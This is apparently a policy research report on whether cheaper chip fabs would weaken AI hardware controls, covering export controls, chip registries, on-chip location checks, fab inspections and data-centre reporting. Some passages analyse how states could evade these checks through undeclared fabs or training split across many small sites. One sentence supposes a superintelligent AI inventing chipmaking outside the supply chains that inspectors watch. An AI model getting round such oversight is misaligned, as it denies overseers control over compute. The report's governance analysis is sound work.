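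Intel's foundry business had an operating loss of about $13 billion in 2024, more than the estimated cost of entry with a small 7 nm-class fab. In July 2025 Intel warned investors that it might stop developing its 14A process if it could not find a major outside customer. Intel could still buy machines and pay engineers, but it could not justify a new process if sales of its own products had to cover the whole cost. Terafab's plan to use 14A may now provide some of the missing demand.

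A shortage of customers and a lack of know-how reinforce each other. Engineers find faults in a process by making many wafers, so a foundry with few orders improves its yields more slowly. This gives customers another reason to stay with TSMC. SMIC avoids this problem because its Chinese customers cannot go elsewhere for advanced chips.

### Which barriers would a cheaper fab lower?

These cases separate four barriers to entry: capital, access to equipment, practical know-how and customers.

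| Barrier | Chinese producers | Rapidus | Intel and Samsung | Effect of a cheaper fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Largely solved by the state | Mostly solved by the state | Solved, though losses strain Intel | Lowers it directly |
| Equipment | No EUV, limited DUV | Can buy from ASML | Can buy from ASML | None, unless the saving comes from a machine outside existing controls |
| Know-how | Improving, with low reported yields | The main problem so far | Strong, but behind TSMC on yield | Makes practice and failure cheaper |
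| Customers | Guaranteed | Few firm orders | Too few | Allows lower prices, but does not remove the risk of switching |

The strongest reason to think cost still matters is that it limits how many states and companies can try to enter the industry. Rapidus needs about 0.6% of Japan's annual economic output. Only four or five countries could pay $25 billion without exceeding that share of output, while about twenty could pay $5 billion.

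Cost also limits how often each of them can fail. If every attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose a government has $50 billion to spend on starting chip production, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success. If an attempt costs $25 billion, the government can try twice and has a 36% chance of at least one success. If an attempt costs $5 billion, it can try ten times, which raises the chance to 89%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. Engineers learn from a failure, which helps the next attempt, but ten attempts that all lack the same necessary machine will probably all fail.

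However, about fifteen countries can already afford a $10 billion fab by the same measure, and most of them are not trying to build one. They can buy Nvidia's chips instead. GlobalFoundries gave up its 7 nm process in 2018 because it did not expect enough revenue to justify the cost, even though its main owner, an Abu Dhabi state fund, could have paid for it. A cheaper fab or more customers might have changed that decision.

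The three cases are also a biased sample, because each concerns producers that had already found the money. They exclude any government that never started because of the price. They therefore show that capital is not sufficient, but they cannot show that it is unimportant.

Cost looks like a secondary obstacle for the producers that Western governments most want to restrict. China would gain little from a cheaper fab that still needed ASML's machines. Cheaper fabs would help most in countries such as Japan, which can buy the equipment and might then afford to spend longer learning to use it. The first new producers would therefore probably be in countries allied with the United States.

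### Do export controls pay for rival machines?

Export controls might eventually weaken the equipment barrier they create. A new toolmaker needs fabs that will buy its early, unreliable machines and report their faults. Normally those fabs would buy a better machine from ASML or an American supplier. If a government bans that sale, the fabs have to buy at home, and the local toolmaker gets revenue and experience.

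SMIC's results show how valuable a protected market can be. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 36% from a year earlier, to $3 billion, and its net profit nearly tripled, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Tom's Hardware attributes most of this to export controls, which cut Chinese AI companies off from TSMC and left SMIC as the only domestic source of 7 nm chips. This has let SMIC raise its prices.

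This evidence is about chips, though, and SMIC's profits help Chinese toolmakers only when SMIC buys from them. SMIC's co-chief executive also said that most of the increase in demand came from products such as power-management chips, rather than processors. Building data centres raises demand for power-management chips and similar products too, but many Chinese foundries can make them.

The timing also makes it hard to credit controls alone. China set up the Big Fund in 2014, four years before Washington began pressing the Dutch over EUV, and probably would have supported its toolmakers without them. But it began recruiting foreign chip experts aggressively in 2019, the year the United States blacklisted Huawei. The threat of being cut off may have made Beijing willing to spend more and Chinese fabs more willing to accept inferior machines.

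There is better evidence that controls have slowed China down. People familiar with the EUV project told Reuters that the restrictions had delayed self-sufficiency for years and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips. Their account is credible partly because they know the project well and many would have reason to play down the effect of American policy. The prototype's reliance on second-hand ASML parts also suggests that stricter enforcement could slow the project further.

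The controls have not produced cheap advanced manufacturing so far, either. The Korea Herald reports that multiple patterning raises production costs and puts SMIC under financial pressure. SMIC's record profits suggest that its customers are paying much of that cost. A protected toolmaker could likewise stay in business selling expensive, mediocre machines, because its buyers have no alternative.

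Relaxing the controls now might not reopen the market to foreign suppliers. According to the Journal's sources, Chinese regulators have privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, and vice-premier Ding Xuexiang called large AI users who refuse domestic chips traitors. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. A state newspaper has an interest in making that claim, but Beijing's purchasing rules make it plausible.

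The controls have therefore probably delayed China's advanced production while strengthening demand for Chinese machines. Those machines may become cheap enough to lower the cost of entry in other countries, depending on how well they work and whether their makers export them. A Chinese lithography machine good enough for SMIC could also equip a fab in a third country, and the US and Dutch governments would have no direct way to block the sale.

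## Which controls on AI hardware depend on there being few producers?

Controls on AI hardware apply at different points between the toolmaker and the data centre, and a new producer weakens only some of them. If Chinese lithography machines equipped a fab in a third country, inspectors could still count the chips it made, and a large data centre full of those chips would still draw as much power as a town.

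| Control | Where it acts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on equipment | Sale and servicing of chipmaking machines | Few toolmakers, all in cooperating countries |
| Export controls on chips | Sale of finished accelerators | Few designers and fabs, with no good substitute elsewhere |
| Chip registries | The fab's output and every later sale | No undeclared fabs |
| On-chip mechanisms | The chip's design | Few chip designers |
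| Treaty inspection of fabs | The production line | Consent from every state with an advanced fab |
| Reporting by data centres and cloud providers | The place where the chips run | Data centres large enough to see |

### The case for regulating fabs

*Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay that the writer Gwern wrote mostly around 2012, makes an early case for regulating fabs. It focuses on emulating whole human brains on computers, which would need enormous computing power. The essay compares the chip industry to a bow tie, with many skills and suppliers feeding a few fabs whose chips go into products of every kind. A coalition of governments that regulated the fabs could therefore slow everything that depends on faster chips.

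Gwern argues that regulation would achieve its aims even if it drove the industry into smaller, scattered fabs. Fabs are centralised, in Gwern's account, because large ones make each chip much more cheaply and because manufacturers get better with each unit they make. Breaking up production would therefore raise prices and slow progress, as the regulator intended.

That reply would fail if somebody invented a small, efficient fab. It also addresses only one goal a government might have, slowing the growth of computing power. Scattered, expensive fabs would do that, but they would make it harder to know who owns the chips. Berglas had proposed a ban on building faster chips but, according to the essay, later decided that governments could not restrict hardware effectively.

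*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and argues that all of them depend on advanced chips continuing to come from few producers, which it calls a "concentration dependency". If more countries learn to make advanced chips, governments lose the leverage that export controls, registries and supply-chain monitoring require.

This seems too broad, because his own list includes cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring and physical inspection of data centres. He rates all three as usable today, and none requires a particular chipmaker. The argument is stronger for functions that manufacturers would have to build into their chips, because a government can mandate those only where it has power over the manufacturers.

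### Export controls on equipment

Under an equipment control, a toolmaker needs a licence to sell a listed machine to certain buyers. The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019 and extended the ban to the company's best DUV machines in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Chinese fabs bought the machines they still could, and by one estimate they now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

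The main proposal to tighten these rules is the MATCH Act, which members of both American parties introduced in April 2026. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries 150 days to match American restrictions. If they did not, the US government could claim authority over foreign machines that contain American technology (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). The deadline could move by up to 90 days (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026).

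In early December, Congress had not yet decided whether to attach the bill to its annual defence legislation. If the bill became law at the end of the month, its longest deadline would expire in late August 2027. The Dutch government has formally rejected the bill as a breach of its sovereignty, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

The bill would also end servicing of machines at designated Chinese fabs, and this may matter more than a ban on new sales. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but IO+ reports that yields would start to fall within 12–18 months without ASML's maintenance.

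But it could also cause ASML to lose control of those machines. A lithography specialist told Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to a Chinese toolmaker, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. Using its leverage now could therefore leave Washington with less of it later.

Even where equipment controls work, they raise costs more than they prevent production. Industry insiders estimate that advanced chips made on older machines have a yield of about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. At that yield, a Chinese fab must process twice as many wafers for the same output.

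This control depends on there being few toolmakers, regardless of how many fabs they supply. Besides ASML, the MATCH Act would affect Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. If a new fab needs machines from all three companies, the Dutch, US or Japanese government could hold up the project. A toolmaker outside those countries is a more serious threat to the control than a new fab. Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the broker Bernstein.

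### Export controls on chips

Chip controls apply to the finished accelerator. The United States requires an export licence for chips above set performance thresholds. It can apply its rules to chips made in Taiwan because the designers and toolmakers rely on American technology.

In practice these controls are looser than a ban. The US government has let Nvidia keep selling some advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, according to IO+. The Commerce Department recently closed a loophole that had let restricted countries use AI chips in foreign data centres, although IO+ notes that exemptions remain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress on December 1st, but Hindustan Times reports that he did little to calm fears that the company had been lax about where its chips end up.

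A licence is checked at the point of sale, so it cannot show where a chip goes afterwards. Ansari points out that the controls rely on someone being able to detect resale through third countries, but provide no way to do so. More chip designers and distributors would make resale harder to detect.

A new producer also limits the harm a refusal to sell can do. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, a buyer that can get enough of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs pays up to 3.4 times as much for the same peak speed as a buyer of Nvidia's B300s. If a cheaper production method let Huawei cut its price by 25%, that multiple would fall to about 2.6. The control would still raise a project's costs, but a government could no longer use it to stop the project altogether.

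Chip controls work only if there are few designers and few fabs, or at least if the chips they cover are much better than the best chips they don't cover. Dozens of new fabs would weaken the controls only slightly if they all made Nvidia's designs under licence, but one capable designer with its own source of wafers in a country outside the controls could weaken them a great deal.

### Registries that follow chips from the fab

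A chip registry records who owns each AI chip from the day it leaves the fab. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how such a registry could support checks on AI training. A group of governments would monitor the production lines at every advanced fab, perhaps with continuous video, to count the chips it makes. Each company that then cuts, packages or ships them would be responsible for any that go missing. The registry would link every finished chip's serial number to its owner and record later sales.

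The chips would also save occasional digital fingerprints of the model they are training. Inspectors would choose chips at random from the registry, confirm that the owner still has them, and compare the fingerprints with the owner's account of its training runs. If a share φ of the chips holds evidence of a forbidden run, the chance of finding at least one of them in *s* inspections is

*1 − (1 − φ)ˢ*

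On Shavit's assumptions, an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could carry out a training run of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in a year using only 314 of them, or about 0.3% of the total (φ). Roughly 770 inspections spread over the year would give a 90% chance of catching the run.

Shavit calculates that about 232 inspectors could use the same method to detect a run of this size anywhere in the world, assuming a stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

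However, better training methods cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, so a forbidden model would leave evidence on fewer chips. If the stock of chips stayed the same, detecting an equally able model two years later would take nine times as many inspections, which would require about 2,100 inspectors.

An undeclared fab is a worse problem, because its chips would not be in the registry and could never come up in the random draw, however complete the records of other chips were. Even at a 25% yield, the small 7 nm-class fab discussed earlier could make 360,000 accelerators a year. If each were half as fast as an H100, a year's output would equal about 180,000 H100s.

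By contrast, a larger number of declared fabs would be manageable. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips at 14 nm or below, while the IAEA monitors over 700 nuclear facilities. If cheaper technology raised the number of advanced fabs to 100, inspectors would need more money and staff but not a new method.

*Slowing Moore's Law* considers it unlikely that anyone could build a fab in secret, because of its size, special construction, and use of power and water. It puts one fab's power demand at 55–65 megawatts. If power use scaled with capacity, a fab with a tenth of the capacity would need about 6 megawatts, which many ordinary industrial sites use. The smaller fab would still need lithography machines, and Shavit suggests tracking the supply of those to find new fabs. The registry therefore depends on there being few toolmakers, even if it can work with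 many fabs.

Governments could also count AI chips by tracking memory sales. A new processor maker would probably have to buy high-bandwidth memory from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron, and a government could require those firms to report who buys it. An unexplained order for enough memory to equip 360,000 accelerators would be easy to notice. This check would fail if the newcomer made its own memory or used the kind found in phones, as one version of Huawei's chip apparently does.

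Registries of this kind remain proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for a global version in which auditors would compare fabs' production logs with customs records and cloud companies' purchases, sometimes without warning. In April 2026 Ansari judged that chip registries needed engineering work but no basic research.

### Mechanisms inside the chip

A mechanism built into a chip could give a government some control over it after it is sold. One version would verify the chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Other proposals would count the operations a chip performs, or make it stop working unless a regulator renews its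 licence.

Ansari expects location checks to be possible soon, because Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could respond to them. He cites an estimate that several dozen servers could run the checks for less than $1 million over several years. Methods for counting operations are much less advanced. He found no working prototype in his review, and licences enforced inside the chip also need years of research.

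The owner of a chip can attack any mechanism inside it, and a well-funded state is better equipped to do so than a company. Ansari argues that a breakable mechanism is good enough if it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for most owners and, when the owner is a state, leaves signs of tampering that inspectors can find. Attacks that require work on each chip separately are also hard to repeat across thousands of chips.

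Controls built into chips, such as location checks, depend mostly on there being few chip designers. If Nvidia used ten foundries instead of one, it could still put the same location check in every chip. But a Chinese company that designed its own accelerators would have no reason to include a check for the US government, and could even advertise that its chips lacked one. More burdensome controls make unrestricted chips more attractive to buyers, so the availability of other producers limits how much a government can demand of Nvidia.

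New fabs add a smaller risk, which is that states could secretly change chips during design or manufacturing. Ansari considers this a greater danger from states than attacks on individual chips, because one change could affect a whole production run. Other governments would have to trust each new fab or check its work. Public designs would help, but inspectors would also need to compare finished chips with them.

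### Inspecting fabs under a treaty

A treaty could give foreign inspectors the right to enter fabs and data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a detailed draft of such a treaty. Each country would have 120 days to move every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to a declared site. Countries would list the chips and their serial numbers, update the list every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

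The draft has no legal force, and it acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors carried out hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons.

Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many governments do not recognise it as a state. The draft cites a precedent from nuclear policy. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but IAEA inspectors visit its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC's fabs.

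A treaty on inspecting fabs would depend less on the number of fabs than on the number of governments that must consent. Twenty fabs in three countries would be easier to inspect than ten fabs in ten countries, because fewer governments could refuse. The United States and China would have to join in any case.

Cheap fabs would also shorten the warning time if a government broke the treaty. The draft estimates that, if existing AI chips and the supply chain that makes them disappeared, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. That delay, which gives others time to respond, would be much shorter if a country could quickly equip a fab with its own machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, raise the related worry that a superintelligent AI system might invent a way to make advanced chips without the supply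 chain that inspectors were watching.

### Data centres stay visible whoever makes the chips

Cloud companies already record which customers use their chips and for how long, for billing. A government could require them to verify customers' identities and report very large jobs. It could also require any company with a large cluster of its own to declare it.

The United States introduced such rules in 2023. Executive Order 14110 applied to clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast internal networks. That is about 100,000 H100 chips at the speed Shavit uses. The government revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari still regards it as evidence that governments can run such a reporting system, although nobody tested whether the reports would have been accurate. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations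 to train, but it also relies on companies' self-reported figures.

None of these rules depends on there being few chipmakers. The cloud computing market is already less concentrated than the markets further up the supply chain. Akimitsu gives it a concentration score of 1,410, equivalent to about seven firms of equal size, which is still few enough to regulate. This is the best reply to the claim that hardware governance would fail if fabs became cheap.

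Less advanced chips may make a data centre easier to find. As calculated earlier, 100,000 of Nvidia's B300s draw 100–140 megawatts, while enough Huawei chips to match their peak speed draw about 400 megawatts. A newcomer with an older process would therefore need more power and cooling than a TSMC customer for the same peak speed.

Scher and Thiergart question whether data centres will stay visible. They argue that a determined state could divide its chips among many ordinary-looking sites and train one model across all of them. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would equal a cluster of 100,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. They think a state could afford this even if splitting up the work raised its cost by 30%.

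Their numbers make hiding look feasible for a state with Nvidia's chips, though harder for one that has to use its own. At 6 megawatts per site, matching 100,000 B300s would take about 17–23 sites with Nvidia's chips and 67 with Huawei's. Each extra site adds staff who might talk and network connections to conceal. Training across distant sites has also been proven only for models far smaller than the leading ones. Ansari cites companies that have trained models with up to ten billion parameters this way.

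Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should track chips from the fab and also monitor data centres. They accept that monitoring data centres alone might be enough for a government regulating its own companies, which are less able to hide and have more employees who could report them. But in an agreement between rival states, monitoring data centres cannot fully replace control over chip production, because spotting a data centre in a satellite image gives outsiders no way to shut it down.

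### What cheaper enrichment did to nuclear controls

Writers on AI governance often look to nuclear policy for precedents. Ansari compares limits on advanced lithography with limits on uranium enrichment, although he calls the parallel imperfect. Enrichment is a useful case here because it became much cheaper and easier to hide.

The main American enrichment plants of the Cold War used gaseous diffusion, which pumped uranium gas through thousands of barriers. The plants occupied some of the largest buildings in the world and used as much electricity as a city. Gas centrifuges later did the same work in much smaller plants, with roughly a fiftieth of the electricity. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later supplied Libya, North Korea and Iran, which built one of its plants inside a mountain.

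Cheaper plants strained the nuclear control regime, but it survived. Governments added controls on specialised parts, and inspectors gained wider rights to look for undeclared sites. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. *Slowing Moore's Law* describes this record as encouraging and argues that the most advanced technologies are easier to suppress than old, simple ones. That is less reassuring for AI, because a state that wants a large cluster may find a 7 nm-class process good enough, and that process was the leading edge in 2018.

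Several differences make AI hardware easier to control than nuclear weapons. A bomb needs a small, roughly fixed amount of enriched uranium, which stays useful for a very long time, while an AI developer needs many thousands of chips. Competitors also keep making better chips, so a hidden fab must keep running and improving. Running AI chips takes a lot of power, whereas a stored weapon needs hardly any.

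Other differences make chips harder to control than enriched uranium. Training an AI system to a given level of ability takes fewer chips every year. Chips also have far more peaceful buyers. Nuclear inspectors work under a treaty that nearly every country has joined, and AI has no comparable treaty. A technology that made chips easier to produce, as the centrifuge did for enriched uranium, would therefore arrive before there were institutions like those that helped contain the centrifuge.

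### Who gets the cheaper method?

The effect of cheaper fabs on governance depends heavily on who controls the technology. The table compares four possible outcomes with the situation in late 2026.

| Control | One allied firm owns it | Many allied firms have it | A rival state has it | Small groups can buy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment exports | Possibly stronger | Works if all supplier states agree | Fails against the rival and its customers | Fails |
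| Chip exports | Slightly stronger | Harder to coordinate | Much weaker | Fails against groups with a fab |
| Registries | Little change | More fabs to monitor | Large gap unless the rival joins | Many chips missing |
| On-chip mechanisms | Little change | Works if every designer must include them | Missing from the rival's chips | Missing from home-made chips |
| Fab inspection | Little change | More governments must consent | Depends on the rival's consent | Too many sites to find |
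| Data-centre reporting | No change | No change | Works outside the rival's territory | Works only for large sites |

**One allied firm owns the method.** Substrate's plan comes closest to this outcome, because the company wants to keep its machine in its own American fabs. If the plan worked and other companies came to depend on the machine, the US government would control a bottleneck without having to persuade the Dutch government. The MATCH Act dispute shows how valuable that could be. Foreign fabs would also have no machine to take apart.

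Control over chip sales would increase only slightly. Logic dies make up so little of an accelerator's component cost that a 25% saving on them would cut the total by only about 3%, which would hardly draw buyers away from a rival's chips. A single owner would also be an obvious target for spies, and China's existing DUV machines would keep running.

If many allied firms had the cheaper manufacturing method, Japan, South Korea and several European countries might make advanced chips for themselves. This would reduce the world's dependence on Taiwan, where a war or an earthquake could now stop most production of AI chips. Even brief accidents matter in a concentrated industry. In 2010, a voltage drop of less than a tenth of a second at one Toshiba memory plant reduced the world's output of flash memory by 7.5% for the quarter, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*.

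But export controls would need more governments to agree. If each supplier state had a 90% chance of maintaining a ban in a given year, independently of the others, all of them would do so with a probability of

*0.9ⁿ*

where *n* is the number of states. That is 73% for three states and 35% for ten. Real governments influence one another, so the numbers are only a guide, but a restricted buyer needs just one willing seller. Allies could reduce the problem by agreeing on common rules before the new fabs open, while they still depend on one another for machines.

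If a rival state such as China had the method, this would do most damage to the controls that the United States can impose without that state's agreement. China could equip its own fabs, sell chips to countries that the United States had refused to supply, and perhaps sell them chipmaking machines. Fab registries and inspections would work in China only if Beijing accepted them.

Scher and Thiergart note that the United States might be able to regulate the most advanced AI through domestic law, without an international agreement, if strong export controls on chips preserved its lead and very strong cybersecurity protected its AI models from theft. If China could produce comparable chips in quantity, the two governments would instead have to negotiate or accept that neither could restrain the other. Gwern doubted in 2012 that China would join an agreement to slow chipmaking, because it put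 economic growth first and saw international rules as a Western tool. China would have more to offer in such a negotiation if it had many advanced fabs, but it would also have more to give up.

If a company or criminal group could buy a working fab as easily as a machine tool, controls on production would largely fail. Reporting by large data centres would still work, and governments could still monitor sales of high-bandwidth memory if the groups could not make their own. No technology discussed so far comes close to making this possible. The cheap fabs on sale today make chips far too simple for AI, and a small 7 nm-class fab would cost around $10 billion, including process development.

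Better algorithms could cause much the same problem without any change in fabs. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 of the same chips in five years. A small group could buy that many, and they would fit in an ordinary office building.

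## How likely is a reversal, and would controls have time to adapt?

Since the 1970s, chipmakers and their suppliers have repeatedly promised to change how chips are made, often by a given date. Comparing those dates with what happened gives a rough base rate for today's promises. It also indicates how much time governments would have to adjust their controls after a convincing new machine appeared.

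### X-rays and EUV

In 1970 many engineers expected optical lithography to fail once features approached one micrometre (1,000 nm). X-rays have much shorter wavelengths, and by the late 1970s their supporters also thought they would be cheap. *X-Ray Lithography in Japan* (Clemens, Hill and colleagues, 1991) recounts their argument that putting an X-ray source into a simple printer would cost less than adding the precise lenses of the coming optical machines, which people expected to sell for more than $200,000.

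The masks and resists were expensive to develop, and the resists needed a brighter X-ray source. Companies turned to synchrotrons, ring-shaped particle accelerators that cost $20–25 million each, according to AIP's *Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X-Ray Lithography*. A complete system with 10 to 20 printing stations cost almost $100 million, or $5–10 million per station, when an optical machine cost about $2 million. A chipmaker also had to buy the whole ring at once, much as a small fab would have to buy all of xLight's shared laser.

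Clemens and colleagues asked Japanese companies and laboratories when they expected to use X-rays in volume production. The answers ranged from 1995 to 2000, and 1998 was the most common. In April 1998 IBM was printing one layer of its PowerPC processors with X-rays, though The Chip Insider's *IBM using 1X x-ray lithography* (1998) presumed that yields were terrible. Later that year, in a Semiconductor Digest article, IBM's engineers still called X-rays the best option for future manufacturing. Mass production never followed, because optical machines kept improving. Engineers in 1970 had doubted that a fab could print features narrower than about ten wavelengths, but by 1991 fabs were printing features less than two wavelengths wide.

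EUV did reach mass production, but very late. Intel (2001) expected test machines by 2003 and production machines by 2005, and expected EUV to dominate before the end of the decade. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, predicted volume production in 2006. According to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML, the company shipped its first prototypes in 2006 and its first production machine in 2013, and the first product with an EUV-made chip, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019. The delay grew from three years for the prototypes to eight for the production machine and thirteen for volume production.

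Much of the delay came from the light source, which had to reach 250 watts before a machine could expose 125 wafers an hour. Chipmakers then needed one or two more nodes to adapt their masks, resists and design software. EUV took this long even though the industry's three largest customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, had agreed in 2012 to help pay for the work.

Sceptics made mistakes too. In *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it*, the engineer Pease (2005) argued that a new technology must be ten times better to displace an established one, and called it irrational to keep pursuing EUV. He was right to see no prospect of replacing optical lithography within ten years, but wrong to dismiss EUV.

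High-NA EUV has kept much closer to its schedule. In 2022 ASML expected volume use in 2025, and by 2026 Intel was using the machines for some layers. High-NA improves a machine that chipmakers already know how to use, which probably explains the shorter wait. A High-NA machine costs about twice as much as an ordinary EUV machine.

### Larger wafers and stamped patterns

In May 2008 TSMC announced an agreement with Intel and Samsung to start moving to 450 mm wafers in 2012 (TSMC, 2008). This fitted the roughly ten-year interval between earlier moves, to 200 mm wafers in 1991 and 300 mm wafers in 2001. By January 2014 the target for volume production was 2018 or 2019 (McLellan, 2014, *The State of 450mm Wafers. And Intel Gossip*). The companies' joint research programme wound down at the end of 2016 (McGrath, 2017, *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon*).

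Competition did more than physics to end the project. According to SemiWiki's summary of an interview with Shang-Yi Chiang, then TSMC's head of research, he warned TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, in 2013 that moving to bigger wafers would tie up too many of TSMC's engineers and mainly help Intel and Samsung, which were then larger. He saw bigger wafers as a way for "a big guy" to "squeeze the small guy out". Toolmakers also could not see how they would recover their investment. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, cites a 1997 study which found that a wafer size stays in production for about 24 years so that everyone can recover what they invested.

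If Chiang was right, 450 mm wafers would have lowered the cost per unit of silicon but made it harder for a small producer to compete. A newcomer would have had to buy larger machines and find enough orders to fill them.

Nanoimprint's supporters have missed more than one target date. In 2008 Levenson, the editor of a lithography magazine, reported that Molecular Imprints, which Canon later bought, planned a high-volume machine for 2010 that would be cheaper to run than EUV. Toshiba and SK hynix aimed for practical use in 2017 (Toshiba, 2015), and Clarke, in *Toshiba adopts imprint litho for NAND production*, reported a plan to start making flash memory with nanoimprint in fiscal 2017. Canon delivered a machine to Toshiba's memory business in July 2017 and promised a much lower cost of ownership (Canon, 2017).

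In March 2018, the last month of that fiscal year, *Updates of nanoimprint lithography for production and applications for next generation memory* (2018) still described the machines as ready for production. Meanwhile, flash makers had begun stacking memory cells in layers, so they had less need for finer lines. SemiAnalysis calls nanoimprint the wrong bet for Canon.

| Technology | Promise | What happened | Effect on cost |
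|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray lithography | Volume use in 1998 | IBM printed one processor layer, but mass production never followed | No saving; each station cost far more than an optical machine |
| EUV | Volume production in 2006 | Volume production in 2019 | Fewer exposures, but more expensive machines |
| 450 mm wafers | Transition to begin in 2012 | Joint programme ended in 2016 | None |
| Nanoimprint | High-volume machine in 2010, flash production in fiscal 2017 | Still "ready for production" in March 2018; Canon shipped one to a research consortium in 2024 | No proven saving on advanced chips |

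### What the record implies

None of the four technologies reached volume production within five years of its promised date, and only EUV reached it at all. With so few cases, Laplace's rule gives a more cautious estimate than the raw share. It puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at

*(successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2)*

This gives 17% for arriving within five years of the date and 33% for arriving eventually.

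These cases are a biased sample, though, because famous delays are easier to remember than changes that went smoothly. The industry moved to 300 mm wafers, and immersion lithography went from a serious proposal in 2002 to mass production in about five years. With those two included, three of six technologies reached volume production, and the rule gives 50%.

All three successes helped fabs make more or better chips for the money, but none of the six made a new leading-edge fab cheaper to build. The rule gives about a 13% chance of a cheaper fab. The largest chipmakers also supported all three successes, and they wanted to stay ahead and had little reason to make entry easier for others.

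### What published forecasts add

TechInsights projects the price of TSMC's 5 nm wafers in Taiwan and the United States for every quarter until 2035, but sells the figures to subscribers. Substrate publicly forecasts a $50 billion fab by 2030, but that forecast is also part of its sales pitch. The trends Thompson and Spanuth described suggested that the number of leading-edge manufacturers would fall to one between 2026 and 2032, and three remain at the start of that period.

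Forecasts for a Chinese EUV machine range from 2028 to several decades away. Ansari found a similar spread of opinion about China's chip industry as a whole. He cites Belfield, who reports that most assessments put self-sufficiency "years if not decades away", and Cheung, who sees Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. Both could be right, since a Chinese chip can come close to a Western one while SMIC still makes it on ASML's machines.

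The history of EUV narrows the range a little. The projection that the Shenzhen team will make commercial chips in 2043 assumes that ASML had a working prototype in 2001. Hofman writes that ASML only assigned a team to build one that year and shipped it in 2006. Counting from 2006 shortens the gap between prototype and commercial chips to 13 years and moves the date to 2038. An American consortium did have a test machine in 2001, however. Policy could also move the date. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up the rival's own development.

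### The chances for each cost

The table gives the chance that each cost, adjusted for inflation, will be at least 25% lower than in 2026 at the end of 2030 and at the end of 2040. These probabilities are judgements based on the record above and the cost trends, and a reasonable person could halve or double the smaller ones.

| Cost | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the newest fab | 3% | 12% |
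| Price per unit of capacity at the newest node | 5% | 20% |
| Fixed-capability cost (new capacity to match the output of a 2026 fab for 2 nm chips) | 30% | 75% |
| Entry cost (720,000 accelerators a year on a 7 nm-class process, excluding memory) | 15% | 55% |

The most likely causes of a fall in the price of the newest fab are a collapse in demand for AI chips or an end to new nodes. A cheaper lithography machine would not be enough on its own, because lithography is too small a share of a fab's price. The price per unit of capacity is slightly more likely to fall, because faster machines or a revival of 450 mm wafers could lower it without making fabs cheaper.

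In the most favourable estimate from recent nodes, the fixed-capability cost fell about 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. With inflation at 2.5%, that is about 7% a year in real terms, which would reduce the cost by roughly 26% by 2030 and 65% by 2040. At half that rate, the cost would fall about 14% by 2030 and 41% by 2040. A 25% fall by 2030 would therefore require a rate close to the most favourable estimate, but half that rate would be enough to reach 25% by 2040.

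Most of the cost of entry is knowledge rather than buildings and machines. Of the $10 billion that a small 7 nm-class producer might need, about $7 billion is for developing a process. A 25% cheaper fab would therefore lower the total by only 7.5%. Lowering the total by 25% through process development alone would mean cutting that $7 billion by more than a third, perhaps through a licence or by hiring experienced engineers. This becomes easier with time, since most patents on the first 7 nm processes, which entered production in 2018, will have expired by about 2038.

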